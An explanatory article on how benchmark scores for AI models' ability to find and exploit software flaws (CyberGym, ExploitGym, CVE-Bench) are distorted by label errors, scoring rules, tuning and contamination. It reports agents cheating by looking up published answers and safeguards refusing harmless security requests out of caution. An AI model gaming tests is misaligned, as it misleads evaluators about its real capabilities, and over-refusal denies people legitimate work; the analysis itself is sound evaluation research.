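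The earlier of Microsoft's two published analyses of MDASH's failures gives depthfirst some support. It covers the failures when MDASH scored 88.45%. Of the findings in the wrong part of the code, 82% came from tasks with vague descriptions that named neither a function nor a file. Other attempts failed because the agent prepared its input for the wrong fuzzing tool. The 82% figure would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks MDASH solved also had vague descriptions.

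In the later analysis, Microsoft traced 52 failures to three stages of MDASH's work:

| What went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| The system did not identify the intended flaw | 8 |
| It identified the flaw but dismissed it as a false alarm | 10 |
| It could not produce a working input | 34 |

Some descriptions were again too general, but most failures occurred after MDASH had found the right flaw. Its agents struggled with complicated file formats, ran out of time or built the program differently from the grader. When Microsoft tried newer models on the 52 tasks, they solved between 19 and 23, depending on the combination, so at least 23 of the failed tasks were solvable.

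This analysis can't settle the argument about the standard score, because Microsoft counted any crash as a success. Under that rule, a correct input passes even if the fix was incomplete, and so does an input that triggers a different flaw. Mythos 5 crashed the old program in all but 0.6% of tasks, so nearly all of its failures under the standard check involved an input that crashed the old program but did not pass. Some of those inputs hit the wrong flaw, and others may have been correct inputs that also crashed an incompletely fixed version.

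The high scores therefore refute a strict ceiling but not depthfirst's narrower claim that gaps above 90% are hard to interpret.

### What "85% of known flaws" means

CyberGym contains only flaws that Google's fuzzing service had already found, mostly memory errors. These are not a random sample of known flaws, so a headline such as "AI reproduces 85% of known flaws" would misreport GLM-5.3's result. "Reproduces" is also too strong, since the share falls to 78.8% if the input must hit the target.

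An agent looking for an unknown flaw has no description of where to look or what type of error to expect. It also has to decide whether a suspicious piece of code is worth pursuing and whether other people already know about the flaw. CyberGym's standard level doesn't test these decisions. Correcting every label in the test would make its score a better measure of reproduction, but the score still wouldn't measure discovery.

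Nobody can calculate recall on unknown flaws, because nobody knows how many there are. Developers can only test a system on old code and see whether it finds flaws that people discovered later. Microsoft tested its system, MDASH, this way on two parts of Windows, and it found 96% of 28 old flaws in one and all seven in the other. Seven out of seven is compatible with a true rate as low as about 65%, and Microsoft warns that the results don't predict the rate for future flaws. Microsoft also designed MDASH's agents by studying past CVE records and their patches, which could have given the agents an advantage on old flaws.

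One Anthropic test comes closer to discovery. The model gets a fully patched program from the OSS-Fuzz collection and an entry point for inputs, with no hints about any particular flaw. Mythos 5 caused a memory-related crash in 80.0% of about 830 cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7% and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. The scoring doesn't use old fixing commits or descriptions. However, Anthropic chose entry points with known crashing inputs, so 80% isn't the chance of finding a flaw in an arbitrary program.

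Results look very different on other kinds of software. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests agents on 100 private web applications and programming interfaces, without source code or hints. An agent must complete four stages of an attack to solve one. On 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 of 100. The same model caused a crash in 79.4% of cases in Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test. Both figures are correct, but the claim that "the model finds most flaws" would fit only the OSS-Fuzz test.

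### How developers and governments use the scores

When AI companies release a model, they often publish a system card, which describes its test results and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 reports one attempt at each of the 1,507 CyberGym tasks, including those that Ding and Wu later found inconsistent. In the card, Anthropic also assigns the model to one of two risk tiers. A Tier 1 model can help people carry out attacks with known methods, but needs their help to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run large operations alone and develop new methods of attack.

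Anthropic put Mythos 5 in Tier 1 but added safeguards because of its strong performance across the tests. Neither tier has a CyberGym threshold. Lowering its CyberGym score of 83.8% by six or seven points would therefore not obviously change the decision, which was also based on exploit tests and the company's view of what the model could do without human help.

Anthropic has since retired CyberGym "due to saturation", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September. The card instead includes ExploitGym, which has 869 tasks, some built from CVE and OSV records. In each task, the agent gets an input that triggers a flaw and must exploit that flaw to run unauthorized code and read a secret.

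Agents sometimes reach the secret through a different flaw, so an AI judge checks whether they used the intended one. This addresses the weakness that Ding and Wu found in CyberGym's grading. ExploitGym's developers validated the judge against runs that experts had reviewed. But in Anthropic's tests, the judge is the same model as the agent, so a model that mistakes one flaw for another during the task may repeat the mistake when it grades itself. ExploitGym's developers also told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow an agent to run its own code, even with standard protections turned off, which limits the highest score an agent can reach.

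According to Epoch AI, OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 web applications in CVE-Bench and gives the model neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, lists a score of 93.1% for GPT-5.5. One faulty application out of 34 can change a score by 2.9 points. The choice of applications could matter even more, because a model that scored 93.1% on those 34 would score 79% on the full set if it failed the other six.

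Government evaluators rely less on old vulnerability records. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic a summary of its tests for the Mythos 5 card. It based its conclusions on narrow security tasks and three simulated networks, in which an agent must break into one machine after another until it reaches a fixed goal. Mythos 5 completed one of these networks in six of ten attempts. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. CyberGym is in the UK government's public collection of AI tests, but the institute's summary doesn't mention a CyberGym score.

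Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for testing leading models. Secret tasks are harder to train on, but outside researchers can't audit them as Ding and Wu audited CyberGym, so any label errors may last longer.

### The cost of being wrong

A developer that underestimates a model may release a powerful attack tool with weak safeguards, and other people will bear much of the harm. Overestimating the model may lead the developer to block useful security work. Anthropic writes that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, will continue to block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution".

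Suppose that failing to restrict a dangerous model does nine times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. Restricting a model then does less harm on average whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Finding many wrong labels in a test is not a reason for a developer to be less cautious, because the added uncertainty may leave that chance well above 10%.

The right correction also depends on who uses the score. For someone worried about attacks, the share of tasks with any crash is more relevant than the share of target hits, but it can exaggerate the danger. Opus 4.8, for example, crashed the program in 95.7% of CyberGym tasks but rarely wrote a working exploit for Firefox. A company choosing a defensive tool worries instead that an inflated score may lead it to trust a tool that misses flaws.

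### Larger distortions

Several other problems can change a score at least as much as label error does. One is the software around a model. Fudan University's system, Whitzard, scored 91.2% on CyberGym with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its only model. China Science Daily reports that this is 14.5% higher than DeepSeek's own result, apparently meaning percentage points. Another problem is that agents look up published answers. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 37.1% of passes by 22 models on a different set of security tasks involved cheating.

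| Cause | Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Passes not confirmed to hit the target | GLM-5.3, standard and corrected scores | 6.6 |
| Changed test conditions | Opus 4.6, original and revised scores | About 7 |
| Software around the model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Whitzard and in DeepSeek's own test | 14.5 |
| Cheating | Average pass rate of the 22 models, with and without cheated passes | 15.4 |
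| Scoring rule | Mythos 5, any crash and standard check | 15.6 |

These figures come from different models and tests, so they can't be added together. Ding and Wu turned off the agent's web tools, so GLM-5.3 couldn't search for answers, but its training data may still have included descriptions of the flaws. CyberGym's tasks have been public since 2025, and the training data for Mythos 5.1 runs to June 2026.

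Developers can also tune a system to the test, and nobody has measured how much this adds to the top scores. TrendAI developed its system over 60 rounds. The system records what succeeded and failed, and has stored more than 15,500 working inputs from over 180 projects. CyberGym covers 188 projects, so some of those inputs may be answers to its tasks or to very similar ones. If the 97% counts every task solved in any of the 60 rounds, it also can't be compared with a score from a single attempt. During the test, Microsoft withheld OSS-Fuzz's stored inputs from MDASH because they might include known answers.

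### New flaws that maintainers confirm

A new flaw that a maintainer confirms is evidence of skill that doesn't depend on existing labels. CyberGym's project page gives results for the two models that searched 431 projects without descriptions. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which led to seven confirmed new flaws, and GPT-5 caused 56, which led to 22. The page concludes that CyberGym scores correlate strongly with the ability to find flaws in real software. The two models do rank in the same order on the test, but two are too few to show a correlation, because any two models that differ on both measures will appear either perfectly correlated or perfectly opposed.

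Epoch AI counted the serious new flaws recorded by 21 major organizations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so Epoch AI can't tell how much of the increase came from a better model and how much from a larger search. A larger search with older models might have found many of the same flaws.

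Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest that older tools were already good. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on the code before they tried Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. One heavily checked program is weak evidence about ordinary software, but a model that scores 83.1% on CyberGym evidently doesn't find many new flaws in every program.

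Epoch AI expects its counts of new flaws to keep growing, because a flaw can take time to appear in the public record after someone discovers it. Counting only published flaws would therefore make a recent model look worse than an older one whose findings have had longer to appear. Counting every report instead would give models credit for false alarms.
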